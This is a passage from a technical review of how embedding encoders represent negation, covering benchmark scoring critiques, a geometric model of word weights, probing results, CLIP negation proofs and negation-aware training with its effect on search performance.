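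SAGE also varies where text is removed, but averages the results across positions. Its score for removing half a document therefore combines cuts that change the embedding a lot with cuts that barely change it.

A limit on input length could also have distorted the SAGE scores, though it can't explain much of the low score of Google's model. The model accepts about 2,048 tokens, and the biomedical articles average 4,227 words, so edits near the end of an article may not have reached it. But it scored 0.698 for insertion on both the biomedical articles and Amazon reviews, which are far shorter.

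### Typos, negation and shuffling

Another part of SAGE, called transformation robustness, tests whether damage to the spelling matters less than damage to the meaning. It uses 48,531 documents with summaries, drawn from the biomedical, news and legislative collections. Each document gets six edits. Three are meant to leave the meaning alone:

- random capitals, for a quarter of the characters
- deletion of every tenth character
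- digits in place of four vowels, which turns "negation" into "n3g4t10n"

The other three edits are meant to change the meaning: shuffling the sentences, shuffling all the words, and toggling negations. The paper's main text also mentions synonym replacement and factual changes, and *PTEB* describes SAGE as using synonyms, but the detailed list of six edits includes neither.

The summary serves as a midpoint. A good measure should rate the misspelt versions as most similar to the original document, the summary next, and the versions with a changed meaning last. That makes three conditions:

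1. The summary scores above every version with a changed meaning.
2. Every misspelt version scores above the summary.
3. Every misspelt version scores above every version with a changed meaning.

The results were low for every measure:

| Measure | Bills | News | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein ratio | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.298 | 0.319 |
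| BM25 | 0.256 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.283 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.311 | 0.295 | 0.123 | 0.243 |
| voyage-3-large | 0.316 | 0.324 | 0.047 | 0.229 |
| ROUGE | 0.225 | 0.145 | 0.163 | 0.178 |
| Jaccard | 0.185 | 0.174 | 0.128 | 0.163 |
| embed-v4.0 | 0.164 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.070 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.011 |

#### Two definitions of the score

The paper's main text defines this score as the percentage of documents for which all three conditions hold, but its appendix defines it as the average of the three conditions' separate percentages. A measure that always met exactly one condition would score 0 by the first definition and 0.333 by the second.

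The researchers probably used the appendix's definition, which fits Jaccard similarity's score of 0.163. Shuffling a document's sentences leaves its set of tokens practically unchanged, so its Jaccard similarity with the original stays at about 1. No summary or misspelt version can score above that. Jaccard can therefore meet only the second condition, and it would score 0 under the main text's definition.

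The Levenshtein ratio's score of 0.333, which Goel and colleagues describe as a 67% failure rate, probably means that it met one condition for nearly every document and the other two for almost none. Compared character by character, a text with every tenth character missing is still much closer to the original than a short summary is, and a text with a few negations toggled is closer still.

The embedding models seem to have the same ceiling, since none of them scored above 0.333 on any collection. The simplest explanation is that they almost never met the first and third conditions, so their scores come from the second. If so, multiplying each score by three gives the share of documents for which all the misspelt versions stayed closer to the original than the summary did. That share is about 96% for Google's model, 73% for OpenAI's large model, 69% for Voyage, 21% for Cohere and 3% for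 OpenAI's small model. Other combinations could produce the same averages, and only the results for each condition would show which is correct.

If that explanation is right, the robustness ranking mostly measures how well the models handle badly damaged spelling, and it provides almost no evidence about how they handle negation.

#### Should a summary be closer than a negated document?

The first condition is also a questionable standard. The news articles average 781 tokens and their summaries 56. Toggling the negations in an article reverses some of its statements but keeps the same people, places and events, and leaves the other sentences unchanged. The summary is accurate but omits most of the article's content. Someone checking facts would prefer the summary, but someone looking for articles about the same event could reasonably call the altered article more similar.

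Shuffled sentences are a clearer case. A bill with its sections in the wrong order is hard to use, but it still contains every provision. To meet the first condition, a model has to rate that bill as less similar to the original than a short summary is. Shuffling the words destroys most of the meaning, but a model gets credit for detecting this only if it also rates the other two versions below the summary.

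The negation requirement would be hard to meet even for an encoder that handles "not" well in short sentences, because a small change may barely affect the embedding of a long text, as the *ALEE* results for paragraphs suggest. SAGE does not report results for negation separately.

The same edits appear in SAGE's retrieval test, which adds 18 altered copies of every document to the search collections in BEIR. Some copies have negations added or removed, and others have lost 15% or 50% of their text. The best model, OpenAI's large embedding model, kept an average of 45.7% of its original search quality across the 18 kinds of copy. This average doesn't isolate the effect of negation or removal either. Reasonable results may also lower it. A copy with odd capitals answers a query as well as the original does, but ranking it highly would lower a model's score unless the labels counted the copy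 as correct.

#### What the robustness scores do show

The models differ greatly in how they handle misspelt text. By either definition, OpenAI's small model hardly ever produced the required order, while Google's did much better on all three collections. HEROS found something similar in single sentences, where a one-word typo changed some encoders' embeddings more than a negation did. These results are for 2025 models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* already lists gemini-embedding-001 as a legacy model.

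The edits are heavier than most real typos, though. Few documents have a digit in place of nearly every vowel, and a search engine could undo random capitals by lowercasing text before embedding it. A company choosing an encoder for scanned documents would learn more from testing it on real scanning errors.

### Testing the order instead of the curve

SAGE's documents and edits could support a sounder test that needs no target curve. For each document, the test would check whether removing 50% of the text from a given place lowers the cosine more than removing 15% from the same place. Only the order would count, so an encoder with a narrow range of cosines could score as well as one with a wide range, and a measure that returned the same number for every pair would score zero.

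A word-overlap measure would pass that test easily, because cutting more text nearly always removes more distinct words. A test of meaning should keep the length and position of the cut constant and vary what is removed. If a bill states its main rule twice, for example, cutting one statement should move the embedding less than cutting an equally long exception that appears only once. Negation needs a similar control, where one version reverses an article's main claim and another changes an equally short phrase in the same sentence without affecting the claim.

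## How much each word counts in an embedding

In many encoders, adding "not" to a sentence changes its embedding less than replacing a word with a synonym. Simple geometry would explain this if "not" contributes much less to the embedding than nouns, verbs and adjectives do.

### A sentence as a weighted sum

Suppose an embedding is the sum of one vector per word, and each word's vector is perpendicular to all the others. Call the length of a word's vector its weight. If the weights are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the squared length of the embedding is

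$$S = a_1^2 + a_2^2 + \dots + a_n^2$$

Deleting a word of weight $a$ leaves an embedding with squared length $S - a^2$. The old and new embeddings share every word but one, so their dot product is also $S - a^2$, and the cosine is

$$\frac{S - a^2}{\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{S - a^2}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{S}}$$

Adding a word of weight $b$ leaves the dot product at $S$ and raises the squared length to $S + b^2$, so the cosine is

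$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S}\,\sqrt{S + b^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + b^2}}$$

Suppose a sentence has ten words that each have weight 1, so that $S = 10$, and "not" has weight 0.3. Suppose also that a synonym's vector has the same length as the original word's vector and a cosine of 0.7 with it. If a synonym replaces one word, the nine unchanged words add 9 to the dot product and the synonym adds 0.7.

| Edit | Calculation | Cosine |
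|---|---|---|
| Delete one word | $\sqrt{9/10}$ | 0.949 |
| Replace one word with a synonym | $9.7/10$ | 0.970 |
| Add "not" | $\sqrt{10/10.09}$ | 0.996 |

The negated sentence scores as more similar to the original than the sentence with the synonym does, as it did for the question-answer encoders in HEROS. "Not" would need a weight of about 0.8 to move the embedding as far as the synonym does, and about 3.2, more than three times the weight of an ordinary word, to bring the cosine down to 0.7.

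The formulas contain only squared weights, so light words count for very little. A word with 0.3 times the weight of another contributes only 0.09 times as much to $S$. A word also counts for less in a longer text. Adding the same "not" to a 100-word text gives a cosine of 0.9996, which fits the lower accuracy on paragraphs in *ALEE*.

The deletion formula can also be used to estimate the deleted words' share of $S$, which is 1 minus the squared cosine. In the apple sentence from *SIFTER*, deleting "like" and "fresh" gave a cosine of 0.792, so these two words would account for 37% of $S$. "Because" and "and" would account for only 3%. A share of 37% seems high for two words out of sixteen, and the broken grammar may also have changed the embedding.

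### What the model leaves out

The biggest effect this estimate leaves out is that words change each other's vectors in transformer layers. If adding "not" also turns each of the ten other vectors slightly, to a cosine of 0.9 with its earlier version, the cosine between the two sentences falls to about 0.90 instead of 0.996. "Not" can therefore change the embedding much more through its neighbours' vectors than through its own, which is probably how encoders trained on NLI data separate a sentence from its negation.

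A real encoder can depart far from the weighted-sum model when text is repeated. In a weighted sum, repeating a sentence multiplies every weight by the same number, so the embedding keeps its direction. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, trained a small MiniLM encoder on duplicate questions and gave it "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?". The cosine similarity between the two embeddings was 0.06, and it rose to 0.42 when they repeated each question 100 times.

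Their explanation is that the special token at the start doesn't repeat, so it gets a smaller share of the attention. Most of the attention it loses goes to the words that already dominated the sentence. The encoder's training questions averaged only 14 tokens, so the unfamiliar length may also have contributed.

Xiao and colleagues build on an earlier finding that they call the "entourage effect". After contrastive training, the words that carry the topic dominate the embedding, and the vectors of function words such as "the" and "of" move towards theirs. *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026) reports a similar effect in two language models, ModernBERT and a version of RoBERTa for long texts. In the first layer, function words contained far less information about a document's topic than nouns did, but in later layers they contained almost as much.

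If "not" behaves like other function words, its final vector in "The bridge is not safe" points largely towards bridges and safety. Averaging it with the other words' vectors would then change the embedding even less than the weighted-sum model predicts, unless "not" has also changed those vectors.

### Why training favours words that reveal the topic

The model does not explain where the weights come from. With older methods that averaged word vectors, people often improved the results by giving rare words more weight by hand. Kurita and colleagues argue that contrastive training produces a similar weighting by itself.

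Contrastive training rewards an encoder for telling a sentence's partner from random texts. If a sentence contains "guitar", its partner probably contains other words about music, and a random text probably doesn't. The word "the" gives no such help, because it appears in sentences on every topic. The information gain of a word $w$ measures this difference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(w) = \sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w)\,\log\frac{P(w' \mid w)}{P(w')}$$

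Here $P(w')$ is the frequency of the word $w'$ in all sentences, and $P(w' \mid w)$ is its frequency in sentences that contain $w$. If the presence of $w$ doesn't change how often other words appear, the information gain is 0.

In a simplified example, all words are either music words or other words. If music words make up 10% of all text but 60% of the text in sentences with "guitar", the information gain of "guitar" is $0.6 \log 6 + 0.4 \log(0.4/0.9)$, or about 0.75. If they make up 9% of the text in sentences with "not", the information gain of "not" is about 0.0006.

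Kurita and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, half the squared length of a word's vector is approximately its information gain. Together with the weighted-sum model, this gives a formula for the cosine after deleting a word $w$ from a sentence with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$:

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(w)}{\mathrm{KL}(w_1) + \dots + \mathrm{KL}(w_n)}}$$

Real encoders will follow this formula only loosely, because the proof concerns a lower bound on the training objective, uses dot product instead of cosine to compare embeddings, and doesn't account for how words affect each other.

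It also assumes that every negative example is a random sentence, so it doesn't cover NLI data, where a hard negative can share all the topic words and differ only by a "not".

#### Measuring each word's contribution

Kurita and colleagues tested the theory on real encoders with a method called Integrated Gradients. The method starts with padding tokens in place of all the words and gradually changes this input into the real sentence. Along the way, it adds up how strongly each word's input vector affects the embedding. They then turned the results into one number per word and divided each number by the sentence's average.

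They then fitted a straight line that predicts these contributions from information gain, using sentences from the STS Benchmark. The table shows how much of the variation in the contributions the line explained, before and after the training that turned each language model into a sentence encoder:

| Language model and resulting encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (start token), unsupervised SimCSE | 0.0% | 32.4% |
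| BERT (start token), SimCSE with NLI data | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| BERT (mean), Sentence-BERT | 24.4% | 22.9% |
| RoBERTa (mean), Sentence-BERT method | 4.2% | 31.4% |
| MPNet (mean), mixed data | 0.6% | 21.6% |

Sentence-BERT is the exception, since information gain explained slightly less after training. But the line became about twice as steep, so the gap between informative and uninformative words still widened. A second method, which measures contributions by replacing words with masks, showed similar trends.

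Information gain explains at most a third of the variation. The regression describes words in general, so applying its result to "not" is an inference. It is a reasonable one for encoders trained without hard negatives, since people use "not" when writing about any topic.

Information gain is a weaker guide to how encoders trained on NLI data respond to negation. The two SimCSE encoders in the table follow information gain about equally well, yet in HEROS the one trained on NLI data reacted much more strongly to negation. This is possible because the line is fitted to thousands of words, so a single word has almost no influence on it. An encoder can therefore weight most words by topic and still treat "not" as a special case.

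### Missing from the embedding, or present with little effect

If adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the cosine similarity, the embedding may contain either almost no trace of the negation or a clear trace that has little effect on the cosine. In the second case, a program could still recover the negation from the embedding without retraining the encoder.

As an example of the second case, suppose embeddings have length 1 and reserve one direction for negation. An affirmative sentence has the value 0.2 in that direction, its negation has −0.2, and the two embeddings are otherwise identical. The direction accounts for $0.2^2 = 0.04$ of the squared length, so the cosine between them is $0.96 - 0.04 = 0.92$. A classifier that checks the sign of that one value would never make a mistake, but a paraphrase that changes the rest of the embedding could easily have a cosine below 0.92 with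 the original sentence.

Researchers use probing to test what information an embedding contains. They leave the encoder unchanged and train a simple classifier to predict a property of a sentence from its embedding, such as whether the verb is in the past or present tense (*What you can cram into a single vector*, 2018). If the classifier does well on new sentences, the embedding contains that information. This doesn't prove that the information affects similarity scores or, for negation, that the embedding represents what "not" applies to.

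#### Traces of "not" in other words

In *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models*, Kletz, Candito and Amsili (2024) tested whether "not" changes the vectors of other words in BERT and RoBERTa. They took 40,000 sentences with one "not" and 40,000 without, and picked one word at random from each, excluding "not" itself and auxiliaries such as "did", which would have made the task too easy. A classifier then had to predict from that word's vector alone whether the sentence contained "not".

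Accuracy was between 72.1% and 76.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The "not" could be detected more reliably from words close to it than from distant ones. At the same distance, detection was slightly more reliable from words inside the part of the sentence that the "not" reverses than from words outside it.

When Kletz and colleagues repeated the test with other words in place of "not", they found the same advantage for words in the same clause. The models may therefore be mixing information more within a clause than across clauses, rather than representing the scope of a negation. The test also used individual word vectors from general language models, and pooling or contrastive training could weaken the trace of a negation.

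#### Sentiment in recent text encoders

The closest recent evidence on embeddings of whole texts concerns sentiment. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) tested eleven encoders from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. On one of the two datasets, a linear classifier could tell positive from negative reviews with 77.4% to 91.3% accuracy, depending on the encoder. But across both datasets, the average cosine similarity between two reviews with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments.

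Naser Moghadasi drew a line from the average negative embedding to the average positive one. In the four encoders with reported figures, this direction accounted for only 2.4% to 6.7% of the total variance. As in the small example above, the rest of the variance, which reflects the topic and everything else about a review, largely determines the cosine.

Sentiment is easier to detect than negation because words like "superb" and "dreadful" express it directly. Even a weighted average of GloVe vectors reached 74.7% accuracy. The cosine gaps are hard to compare between encoders because each encoder has its own range of cosine similarities. For example, E5-large had a smaller gap than Qwen3-Embedding-4B (0.023 against 0.029) but was better at retrieving reviews with the same sentiment.

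#### Splitting an embedding into features of meaning

In *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, Opitz and Frank (2022) converted sentence pairs into the same kind of meaning graph that *Sentence Smith* uses. They measured how well the two graphs in each pair agreed on each of 15 aspects, including negation, named entities and quantifiers such as "two". They then checked whether cosine similarities from a 12-layer MiniLM encoder followed that agreement.

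For negation, the correlation was −0.02. The researchers also searched the embedding's 384 positions for a group that tracked negation, but the best group had a correlation of only 0.034. They then retrained the last two layers to give each aspect 16 positions of its own. This raised the correlation for negation to 0.33, and agreement with human ratings on the STS Benchmark rose from 83.1 to 83.7.

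With the retrained encoder, "The man likes cheese" and "The man doesn't like cheese" had a similarity of −0.30 on the 16 negation positions, but their overall similarity was still moderately high. A user would have to check those positions separately to detect the negation.

The embeddings may have encoded negation before retraining, despite the near-zero correlations. The search was limited to whole positions, so it could have missed a direction that runs across many of them. Two sentences without negation also count as agreeing perfectly on it. Most pairs are probably like this, and so many ties would limit the correlation. A linear probe on the same embeddings would have been a better test.

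Sparse autoencoders learn a large set of directions and describe each embedding as a sum of a few of them, which avoids the problem of whole positions. A language model then names each direction based on the texts where it is strongest. *Xetrieval* (2026) applies this method to search embeddings. If the autoencoder learned a direction for negation without anyone looking for it, the size of that direction would show how much negation contributes to the cosine.

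Negation can affect embeddings more strongly than this. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes a competition for encoders trained on NLI data, in which the organisers compared embeddings of artificial sentences that differed in subject, tense and negation. For nearly all the systems, the embeddings of two sentences were clearly more similar when both were negated or neither was.

### Images and sounds

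Some encoders, of which CLIP is the best known, embed captions in the same space as images so that a caption can retrieve matching pictures. CLIP's text encoder clearly represents negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate captions from their negations, and at one of the middle layers these were at least 99% accurate on new captions. In *Similarity Is Not Logic*, Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that negation shifts the final embedding in a fairly consistent direction, with a cosine of 0.62 between the shifts for different objects. Yet searches for an object and its negation, such as "a dog" and "no dog", ranked photographs almost identically. For the negated searches, a photograph without the object outscored one with it only about 12% of the time. Amplifying the part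 of the query vector that the object's name doesn't account for raised this to about 66%, so for many objects the embedding did represent the negation, but too weakly. For "neither A nor B", this part pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it didn't help.

Encoders that match captions with sound recordings behave similarly. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, changed captions from "with" a sound to "with no" such sound. Averaged over five encoders, this moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds with another. Captions with "no" still matched recordings that contained the sound better than recordings that didn't, but the margin fell from 0.072 to 0.018.

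### Can a single vector exclude something?

A search that excludes something has to rank items containing it below items without it. Current encoders often do the opposite. In tests by Vexler and colleagues, the query "dog but not giraffe" scored 0.26, compared with 0.27 for "dog and giraffe". Some researchers argue that better training can't fix this, because no single vector compared by cosine can represent exclusion.

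*SpaceVLM* (2025) makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that no vector can score every image without a cat above every image with one by any fixed margin. But if a vector $v$ scores all cat images above all others, the reversed vector $-v$ scores all the others above the cat images by the same margin, because reversing a vector changes the sign of every cosine. "Not a cat" is therefore no harder to express than "a cat". Reversal also works with real encoders, which don't separate images perfectly. In the CLIP tests by Alshehri and colleagues, the plain query for an object ranked an image with it above an image without it 88% of the time, so the reversed vector would rank the image without it higher just as often.

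Reversing the whole vector would be a bad way to negate an ordinary statement, because "The bridge is not safe" would end up farther from "The bridge is safe" than a soup recipe would. According to *Towards logical negation for compositional distributional semantics* (2020), Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom argued in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"* (2013) that "not red" is still a colour, so they divided a word's vector into parts and inverted only one of them.

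#### A proof and its conditions

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, give a more detailed proof that no space like CLIP's can represent basic image content and also handle negation. Write $t(x)$ for the embedding of a text about an object $x$, $t(\neg x)$ for its negation and $i(x)$ for an image of the object. For negation, they require that for any other object $y$:

1. A text is less similar to its own negation than any other text is: $t(x) \cdot t(\neg x) < t(y) \cdot t(\neg x)$.
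2. An image is less similar to the negation of its content than to an unrelated text: $i(x) \cdot t(\neg x) < i(x) \cdot t(y)$.
3. Two negations are more similar than the two plain texts, since "not a cat" and "not a dog" are both true of most things: $t(x) \cdot t(y) < t(\neg x) \cdot t(\neg y)$.

Kang and colleagues derive from the first requirement, and from others about attributes such as colour, that $t(\neg x)$ must equal $-t(x)$. The third requirement then fails because the two minus signs cancel, which makes its two sides equal.

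For plain objects without attributes, however, all three requirements are compatible. Let the objects have perpendicular vectors of length 1, let each image have the same vector as its text, and let $m$ be one more perpendicular direction that all negations share. Then set

$$t(\neg x) = 0.8\,m - 0.6\,t(x)$$

A text and its negation have a similarity of −0.6, while every other plain text or image has a similarity of 0 with that negation. Two different negations have a similarity of 0.64, and the two plain texts have a similarity of 0. So a single vector can exclude an object in this simple setting. The proof shows that a longer list of requirements cannot all be met at once, but it does not show that negation is impossible.

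#### Ignoring and rejecting

*Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ignoring something from rejecting it. Suppose the query is "a cat without a dog" and two images show a cat, but one also shows a dog. The embedding of the image with the dog has a positive value $\alpha$ in the dog direction, and the query's embedding has the value $\beta$ there. The dog then adds $\alpha\beta$ to its image's score, so $\beta$ must be negative for the image without the dog to score higher. If $\beta$ is 0, the model ignores the dog and the two images tie.

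A single vector can meet this condition because it can have a negative value. The main theorem of Kim, Choi and colleagues is about training. Pulling a query towards its matching images never pushes $\beta$ below 0, because none of those images contains a dog. But contrastive training also pushes a query away from images that don't match, and one that shows a cat with a dog can push $\beta$ below 0. The researchers argue that such examples would in practice teach the model to respond to negation words in general instead of rejecting dogs in particular.

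Several methods that need no retraining also make $\beta$ smaller or negative. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, the *E-SENS* score for a document can be rewritten as

$$d \cdot q - \beta'\, d \cdot q_{\text{excluded}} = d \cdot (q - \beta'\, q_{\text{excluded}})$$

where $\beta'$ is the share of the similarity to the excluded topic that the method subtracts. The right-hand side compares the document with one vector, and dividing by that vector's length to get a cosine would not change the ranking. The method therefore moves excluded documents down the ranking with a single query vector.

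Sammani and colleagues also kept CLIP's single vector and cosine similarity. They shifted the text encoder's internal values towards the negation direction without retraining it. In simple negated searches, the top image was correct 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%, and the top five images included a correct one 98.0% of the time, up from 84.7%.

Scoring the excluded object separately works better than removing its direction from the query. Kim, Choi and colleagues tested both methods on images that all contain the wanted object, some of which also contain the unwanted one. Plain CLIP scored 63.2 in mean average precision, where 100 means that every correct image ranks above every wrong one. Removing the unwanted object's direction from the query raised the score to 73.2, and a separate penalty for images that seem to contain the object raised it to 82.8.

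A single vector can't represent some requests. Suppose an image's score is the sum of the scores for the things in it, and someone asks for images with a cat or a dog but not both. Cats and dogs must each have a positive score for images with one of them to rank above images with neither. An image with both animals then gets the sum of the two scores, so it always ranks above images with only one. A search engine can answer this request only by scoring the two animals separately and combining the scores with a rule.

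## Training encoders to register negation

A single vector can encode negation, and HEROS showed that training on ordinary NLI data already makes encoders sensitive to "not". Several groups have also trained encoders on sentences negated by a program or a language model. This moves the embeddings of negated sentences away from those of the originals, but in the two best-documented cases it also reduced ordinary search performance by about a sixth.

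### SNCSE: a push with a limit

*SNCSE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) started from unsupervised contrastive training on a million Wikipedia sentences. A program parsed each sentence and negated it by rule, producing, for example, "Tom and Jerry did not become good friends". The researchers call these negations soft negatives because they differ less from the original than a random sentence does.

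Write $\Delta$ for the cosine of a sentence with its negation minus its cosine with its positive partner. The extra loss is

$$\max(0,\ \Delta + 0.1) + \max(0,\ -\Delta - 0.3)$$

The first term is positive when the negation's cosine is less than 0.1 below the partner's, and the second when it is more than 0.3 below. In between, this loss is zero and doesn't change the encoder. If the partner's cosine is 0.98 and the negation's is 0.95, then $\Delta$ is −0.03 and the loss is 0.07.

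Using BERT, Wang and colleagues compared four ways of treating the negation:

| Role of the negation in training | Average on seven STS sets |
|---|---|
| None | 78.21 |
| Positive partner | 77.11 |
| Ordinary hard negative | 74.37 |
| Soft negative | 78.97 |

Treating negations as ordinary hard negatives did more harm than treating them as paraphrases. The usual contrastive loss keeps pushing a negation away from the original sentence, with no lower limit on their similarity. At a temperature of 0.05, if a sentence has a similarity of 1 with its partner and 0.9 with its negation, the negation still adds about 0.13 to the loss. The benefit of the soft version was also narrow. In all four language models tested, at least half of the gain came from SICK, a test set where people rate contradictory sentences as fairly closely related.

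The soft loss lowered the most common cosine between a sentence and its negation from 0.98 to 0.90, the point at which the loss stops separating them. Rewording a sentence often lowers the cosine below 0.90, so many negations would still rank as more similar to the original than a loose paraphrase. The four SNCSE encoders in HEROS also gave uneven results.

### CANNOT and NegMPNet

Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, aimed to make automatic measures of text quality sensitive to negation. They wrote an open-source tool that negates English sentences, used it to help build a dataset called CANNOT, and trained an encoder on that dataset.

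The tool parses a sentence and removes the negation if there is one, so "I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris". Otherwise, it negates the main verb, adding "do" or "did" where English needs it. It handles only verbs, and it can misread contractions such as the "'s" in "She's determined", which could stand for "is" or "has".

Most of CANNOT did not come from the tool:

| Source | Negated pairs |
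|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims with refutations | 14,970 |
| Online reviews, negated by the tool | 2,110 |
| Contradictions from a diagnostic NLI set | 154 |
| Contradictions from a test of varied negations | 117 |

The Wikipedia refutations often replace a word with its antonym instead of adding "not". Anschütz and colleagues kept only refutations that had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.55 with the original sentence and differed from it in length by at most three words. They then used a model to paraphrase each original. The dataset includes every pair in both orders, for a total of 68,780 pairs, half of them negated.

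#### One example and its loss

The tool turns the sentence "I enjoyed it so much" into "I did not enjoy it so much". If the original is also paired with a paraphrase, such as the invented example "I really liked it", the contrastive loss treats the paraphrase as the positive partner and the negation as a hard negative.

Suppose the temperature is 0.05, and the encoder at first gives the paraphrase a cosine of 0.85 and the negation 0.92. Leaving out the rest of the batch, which adds almost nothing, the loss is

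$$-\log\frac{e^{0.85/0.05}}{e^{0.85/0.05} + e^{0.92/0.05}} = \log(1 + e^{1.4}) \approx 1.62$$

If training lowers the negation's cosine similarity to 0.40, the loss falls to about 0.0001. The encoder can no longer use shared words to identify the paraphrase, because the negation shares more words with the original sentence than the paraphrase does.

Anschütz and colleagues trained the mixed-data MPNet encoder from HEROS for one pass through the data and called the result NegMPNet. They tested it on DEMETR, which makes controlled errors in translations and measures how much a similarity score drops. The drop increased from 0.14 to 0.65 for a negation and from 0.07 to 0.24 for an antonym.

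#### What it cost

On MTEB, the average over seven kinds of task fell from 58.8 to 57.2. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that the training did not harm the general quality of the embeddings. But that average gives one summarization dataset the same weight as 20 search datasets, and search scores fell on 19 of those 20:

| Search test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (find the counterargument) | 46.5 | 19.5 |
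| SciFact (find evidence for or against a claim) | 65.6 | 30.8 |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 50.0 | 26.9 |
| Duplicate questions, average of 12 forums | 45.0 | 41.5 |
| All 20 datasets | 43.1 | 36.1 |

The first two losses are expected, since in both tests the correct result can contradict the query. That doesn't explain the loss on FiQA, so the encoder must also have lost some general ability to match questions with answers. Even the duplicate-question scores fell. Questions with opposite meanings are probably too rare in those forums for better handling of "not" to raise the scores.

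The size of the loss varies, and a sister encoder, *all-mpnet-base-v2-negation*, lost less on clustering. Its Hugging Face model card describes training on 90% of CANNOT with the same batch size and a single pass. Its clustering scores average 40.6, against 38.5 for NegMPNet and 43.7 for the original. The card has no results for search.

### Negation and hedging written by a language model

Truong and colleagues suspected that earlier training data contained too few kinds of negation. They took sentences from captions, news, simplified Wikipedia and NLI data, and had GPT-3.5 write four negations and two hedged versions of each. Hedging weakens a claim without denying it, with words such as "may" or "possibly". Here is one of their examples, slightly shortened:

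| Kind | Text | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A yellow and black plane is flying in the clouds | – |
| Negated verb | The yellow plane is not flying in the clouds | negative |
| "No" | There is no yellow and black plane flying | negative |
| Affix | The non-flying plane is not in the clouds | negative |
| Opposite word | The yellow plane is grounded | negative |
| Hedging word | A yellow and black plane is reportedly flying | positive |
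| Hedging phrase | It's not entirely clear what's happening, but a plane appears to be flying | positive |

Each negation forms a triplet with each hedged version, so the 31,000 originals that survived filtering gave 248,000 triplets. Some positive partners contain "not", as in the last row, so the encoder can't succeed just by moving the embedding of every sentence with that word.

The data also have flaws. GPT-3.5 left a "not" in the affix example, so the encoder can't learn much about "non-" from that sentence. The prompts' list of hedging words includes "unlikely", "doubtful" and "impossible". "The plane is unlikely to be flying" comes close to denying the original sentence, but the training would treat the two as having the same meaning.

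#### Results for encoders

Truong and colleagues trained the same MPNet encoder with the same type of loss and called the result HedgeMPNet. The table's first two rows show the percentage of correct rankings. The next two show the correlation with similarity labels, multiplied by 100. M3 consists of altered statements from medical papers. The remaining rows show MTEB averages.

| Test | Original MPNet | NegMPNet | HedgeMPNet |
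|---|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 18.1 | 40.6 |
| ExcluIR | 69.3 | 46.8 | 73.1 |
| CANNOT | 34.9 | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| M3 | 16.2 | 51.3 | 47.3 |
| Search | 43.1 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering | 43.7 | 38.5 | 36.9 |
| STS | 80.3 | 77.6 | 77.5 |
| Classification | 65.1 | 70.8 | 69.7 |

HedgeMPNet improved on all four negation tests and scored slightly higher on NevIR than GritLM, a far larger model. NegMPNet has an advantage on CANNOT because it trained on another part of the same dataset. The two encoders improved and declined on nearly the same ordinary tasks.

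Truong and colleagues also compared different training data on a smaller set of search tasks, where the original encoder scored 48.5. Training with only the new negations lowered the score to 30.9, and training with both negations and hedges lowered it to 34.6. Training with only the hedges barely changed it, at 48.8. The new negations therefore seem to have caused the drop, and adding hedges recovered only a little of it. But the hedge-only run barely helped with negation, scoring 9.8 on NevIR, which is surprising because its hard negatives came from an existing negation dataset.

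Training on 10,000 triplets already improved performance on negation. Adding more improved it further but lowered general performance. Truong and colleagues put the best balance at around 150,000 triplets.

#### Results for a larger decoder

Truong and colleagues used the same data to train a language model that reads both texts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They turned the triplets into yes-or-no questions about whether two sentences have opposite meanings, which the model learned to answer.

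| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| ExcluIR | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| M3 | 56.1 | 76.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7 | 63.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75.8 | 75.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.4 | 67.1 |

In many of the new mathematical errors, the model set up the equation correctly and then miscalculated. Truong and colleagues infer that robustness to negation can harm arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that 20 passes through short yes-or-no answers weakened the model's arithmetic, which needs practice in working step by step. Training for just as long on yes-or-no questions unrelated to negation would show which explanation is right.

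Llama did far better on NevIR before this training than HedgeMPNet did after it, but Llama's exact score is less certain because it may depend heavily on the form of the question. Van den Elsen and colleagues got only 29.7% from a Llama 3.1 model of about the same size when they asked it to output a ranking instead of choosing between two documents.

### Reweighting a finished embedding

A semantic adapter leaves the encoder unchanged and multiplies each position of its embedding by a weight. With weights $w_k$, the similarity of two embeddings becomes

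$$\frac{\sum_k w_k^2\,u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,u_k^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,v_k^2}}$$

In the earlier example, a sentence and its negation have 0.2 and −0.2 in one position and a cosine of 0.92. A paraphrase also has 0.2 in that position, but its other positions differ enough that its cosine with the original sentence is only 0.86. If the adapter multiplies that one position by 3, the negation's cosine falls to 0.45 and the paraphrase's rises to 0.89. The paraphrase now scores higher than the negation, with no change to the encoder.

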